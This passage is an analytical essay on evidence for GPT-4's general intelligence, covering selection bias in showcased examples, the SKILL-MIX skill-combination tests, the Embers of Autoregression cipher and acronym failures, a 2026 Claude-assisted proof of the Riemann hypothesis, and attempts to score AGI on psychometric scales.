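Supporters of the paper can correctly reply that one real success is enough to show that something is possible. If the 3D game ran, GPT-4 could write such a game, however many attempts came before it. Selection can make an unreliable model look reliable, but it can't do much for a model with almost no ability. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a working 3D game would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing one, even with a thousand attempts.

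However, if the team chose these examples from many attempts, some of the credit belongs to whoever chose them, because picking the one valid proof out of ten takes mathematical judgement.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. Even if GPT-4 wrote the play on its first attempt, a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would do that one time in 20. Kamar, of the Microsoft team, told the Times that GPT-4's behaviours were "not always consistent". *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) acknowledges its "sporadic displays of ingenuity" but still calls it utterly incapable of reasoning. That verdict seems too strong, since an ability can be real and unreliable, but three examples can't show how sporadic GPT-4's successes were.

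We also tend to generalize from a person's single success. Someone who can turn Euclid's proof into a decent play can probably do the same with another simple proof. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this habit misleads us with AI, because skill at one task doesn't reliably predict skill at similar ones. So even if GPT-4 could write this play every time, we would still need to see it try others.

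Another reply is that the team reported plenty of failures. GPT-4 made basic arithmetic errors, was terrible at tic-tac-toe, and confidently placed a McDonald's at gate C2 of Seattle's airport when it was at B3. Reporting these failures counts against the idea that the researchers wanted to make GPT-4 look flawless, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4 failed at combining fields. To know that, we would need to see the failed attempts, such as bad plays and games that didn't start.

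The public could also try the prompts once OpenAI released GPT-4. This was a useful and fairly easy check, even though the released version differed from the one used in the paper. If the public model wrote ten plays with sound proofs in ten attempts, that would be strong evidence that its success rate was above about 74%, since a model with a lower rate would do this less than 5% of the time.

Outsiders soon did something similar with questions that Marcus had used to embarrass earlier models. *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported correct answers from GPT-4, which was good evidence that it no longer made the old mistakes. But the post also prompted an objection based on Marcus's own advice never to test a model on well-known examples word for word, because they are almost certainly in its training data. The same problem now applies to the Shakespearean proof, since the request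 and GPT-4's answer have been online since 2023 and a later model could have learned from both. A fresh test would need a different theorem and preferably a different playwright.

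## What have stricter tests shown since?

One way to get fresh tests is to choose combinations of skills at random. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the public version of GPT-4 and nine other models this way.

### Drawing the combination at random

They started with 101 language skills, each with an entry or listing on Wikipedia so that any model would have met it in training. Examples are metaphor, self-serving bias, the red herring, and modus ponens (inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q"). They also listed 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. Each test then goes like this:

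1. Draw k skills and one topic at random.
2. Give the model a definition and an example of each skill, and ask for a short text on the topic that uses them all.
3. Let the model revise its answer once, with a limit of k − 1 sentences.
4. Award one point per skill, plus one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the limit.

In one test, GPT-4 had to write about dueling using metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is mostly true to a particular case). It wrote a boast by a duelist whose victory is "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", and who could lose only because of uneven terrain. The text was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 fixed this when asked to check it. The researchers tried some four-skill tests themselves and took more than seven minutes per test on average.

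The number of possible tests grows very quickly with the number of skills combined. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs but 75,287,520 sets of five, and each set can go with any of 100 topics. No training data could include examples of them all, so a model can't rely on memorization. Random draws also stop researchers from publishing only the combinations that suit the model. Researchers can still influence which skills are on the list, and Yu and colleagues left out skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony.

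The table shows how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got full marks, as graded by GPT-4. The harder version gives no credit for a skill if the text names it, and leaves out the 17 most common skills.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harder version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 53% | 40% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 8% | 0% |
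| 5 | 36% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

This is much better evidence than three finished pieces. It also answers Mowshowitz's complaint that the Microsoft team's opening tasks favoured things GPT-3.5 already did well, because GPT-4 was far ahead on combinations nobody had picked for it.

But Yu and colleagues report these rates for the best of three texts that each model wrote per combination. A combination that earned full marks could have had one, two or three perfect texts, so GPT-4's 12% on five skills means that between 4% and 12% of its texts were perfect.

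### Were the combinations really new?

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen before. Suppose an average skill appears in a fraction pₛ of sentences and an average topic in a fraction pₜ, and the training data has L sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of possible combinations that appear in the data is at most about

pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

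They used RedPajama, a public collection of training text, to estimate upper limits of 0.0144 for pₛ, 0.0022 for pₜ and 50 billion for L. With these limits, at most about 7% of five-skill combinations could have appeared in the training text. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% in the harder version, so even if those successes included every combination it could have seen, more than a third were new. For six skills, the limit is 0.1% and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%, so nearly all of those successes were new.

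The five-skill result is fragile. It depends on a dozen successes at most, and the researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills. In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues put the limit at 11% for a training set of two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves almost no gap between the limit and GPT-4's result. They also noted that GPT-4's training set may have been larger. The six-skill result is much safer, because by the same formula the training data would have to be about 80 times larger than the original estimate to explain it.

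Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", a term from a 2021 paper by Bender and others for a model that strings together language without regard to meaning. Yu's team used the term more narrowly, to ask whether a model can correctly use combinations it has never seen. GPT-4 very probably can, but that doesn't settle whether it understands them.

The grading has weaknesses too. GPT-4 graded its own work, though apparently not too leniently. It gave itself full marks on 36% of its five-skill tests, while the second grader, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, gave it full marks on 63%. LLaMA-2 generally gave higher marks and favoured other LLaMA models. Five researchers who graded a few of the texts disagreed with each other about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average. They also gave the point for making sense less often than the model graders, which gave it more than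 90% of the time. So some of the texts with full marks may be rather strained prose.

### Smaller models can learn to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues tested whether much weaker models could learn this ability. They gave two small models extra training on about 14,000 of GPT-4's successful texts, each using at most three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and reasoning, which had appeared only one at a time in the training texts. On three-skill tests, LLaMA-2-13B improved from 4% to 37% and Mistral-7B from 8% to 49%. Mistral-7B also improved from 1% to 26% on four-skill tests, although no training text had used more than three skills.

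Better knowledge of the individual skills doesn't seem to explain this. Training LLaMA-2-13B only on single-skill texts raised its success with one literary or rhetorical skill from 52% to 87%, but its success with pairs of skills stayed about the same (17% before and 15% after).

These results partly support the Microsoft team's case by showing that models can learn a general method of combining skills. But they also make the play and the letter less impressive as signs of general intelligence. If a small model can get much better at combining skills by training on 14,000 short texts, the ability is probably narrower than it looks. Zhao and colleagues also cautioned that the skills they tested were all closely related, unlike number theory and Elizabethan drama.

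Later work suggests that identifying a task's structure is an important part of the difficulty of combining skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that a model learning from examples in the request must identify that a task has several steps, then match each skill to the right step. Its theoretical analysis suggests that if a learner misses this structure, its error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

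### Simple tasks that GPT-4 failed

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked which tasks should be hard for a system trained to predict the next word (autoregression). They predicted that GPT-4 would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve.

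One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet text includes many examples with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but few with others. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of the three common shifts, but fewer than 3% for any other shift. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

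It did badly on rare versions of other tasks as well:

| Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse order | 32% |

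The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers was a useful check because people mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

To test the effect of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences with a shift of 13, but only 13% of the shuffled ones. They explained this with Bayes' rule:

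P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

A coded message has only one correct output, so how common that output is, P(output), shouldn't matter. But if a model is slightly uncertain about how the code works, several outputs are plausible, and it tends to produce the most common one.

McCoy and colleagues picked tasks they expected to be hard, so these scores don't represent GPT-4's usual performance. They used simple requests that didn't ask GPT-4 to work step by step, and said they were showing which tasks were harder, not which were impossible. Even so, GPT-4 showed a striking lack of generality when it mostly failed to decode a shift of 2, which a person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can do.

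GPT-4 could combine six skills in a new way but failed to join the second letters of a few words. This is probably because Skill-Mix accepts any sensible text with the required elements, so GPT-4 can choose one that is easy for it to write, while a cipher has only one right answer, even if that answer looks odd. The play, the letter and the game are much more like Skill-Mix because each could be done in many acceptable ways. For example, GPT-4 could have written any of countless acceptable letters from Gandhi about an electron.

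The pattern weakened in later models but didn't disappear. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. But it decoded only 47% of messages when the answer was very unlikely text, compared with 92% when it was very likely. When the researchers made sorting harder by starting every word with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reported that when language models had to unscramble expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they got 30.2% of common ones right but only 9.9% of rare ones.

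Bubeck and McCoy debated at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in December 2024. Bubeck had said beforehand that he agreed with everything in the Embers paper except its conclusions. The motion, printed in the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), was that the current way of scaling up language models would be enough to produce the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures. The example was P ≠ NP, which roughly states that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

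### A new theorem about primes

Bubeck's own standard was a proof of a theorem that no human knew how to prove, and in 2023 he suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might be the real test. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years. Like GPT-4's Shakespearean proof, it is about primes. It implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by no more than a constant times √x log x.

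Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the 17 million lines of code compiled, that the theorem matched the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

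This evidence avoids most of the problems with the play. Claude couldn't have copied a proof that didn't exist, and the number of failed attempts matters little when one success settles a famous problem. The evidence also doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text. Hardly anyone could read the proof, which is about 60,000 pages long according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

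How much credit Claude deserves is harder to settle. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work extensively over several months, which he argued an AGI wouldn't have needed. Alpöge's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports Marcus. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them. But he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he expected one of its suggestions about the structure of the argument to astonish other mathematicians.

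So Marcus is right that Claude didn't do this alone. His inference about AGI is weaker, since human mathematicians are generally intelligent and also need good colleagues. According to Alpöge, Claude contributed new mathematics, which Bubeck said GPT-4 couldn't do.

None of this shows that GPT-4 had general intelligence. Claude is a different system, and the version Alpöge used came more than three years after GPT-4. Its success is evidence against the view that language models could never produce important new mathematics, but the Microsoft team's 2023 claim was about GPT-4 and has to be tested on GPT-4. Even a deep proof is also an achievement in only one field. GPT-4's inability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that it lacked general intelligence, because no human had proved the hypothesis either.

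### Scoring GPT-4's breadth

Psychologists have long measured the breadth of people's abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that pattern led to the idea of a general factor in intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using this research. *A Definition of AGI* is an exception. Its ten abilities, worth 10 points each, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading model of human cognitive abilities.

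GPT-4 got 18 of its 27 points from general knowledge (8), reading and writing (6) and mathematics (4), the abilities that the play and the letter mostly draw on. It scored zero in on-the-spot reasoning, storing long-term memories, vision and hearing. The zero for reasoning fits badly with the Microsoft team's claim that GPT-4 could solve novel and difficult problems. GPT-5 scored 7 in reasoning.

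Even 27% may be generous, because adding up points lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this because a person with an extreme deficit in one ability usually has trouble functioning overall. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, since neither earned any points for storing long-term memories.

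These scores also don't measure the ability that the three examples were supposed to demonstrate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition measures how many areas a system covers and doesn't require the system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. A model could score well on mathematics and writing without being able to write a proof in the form of a play.
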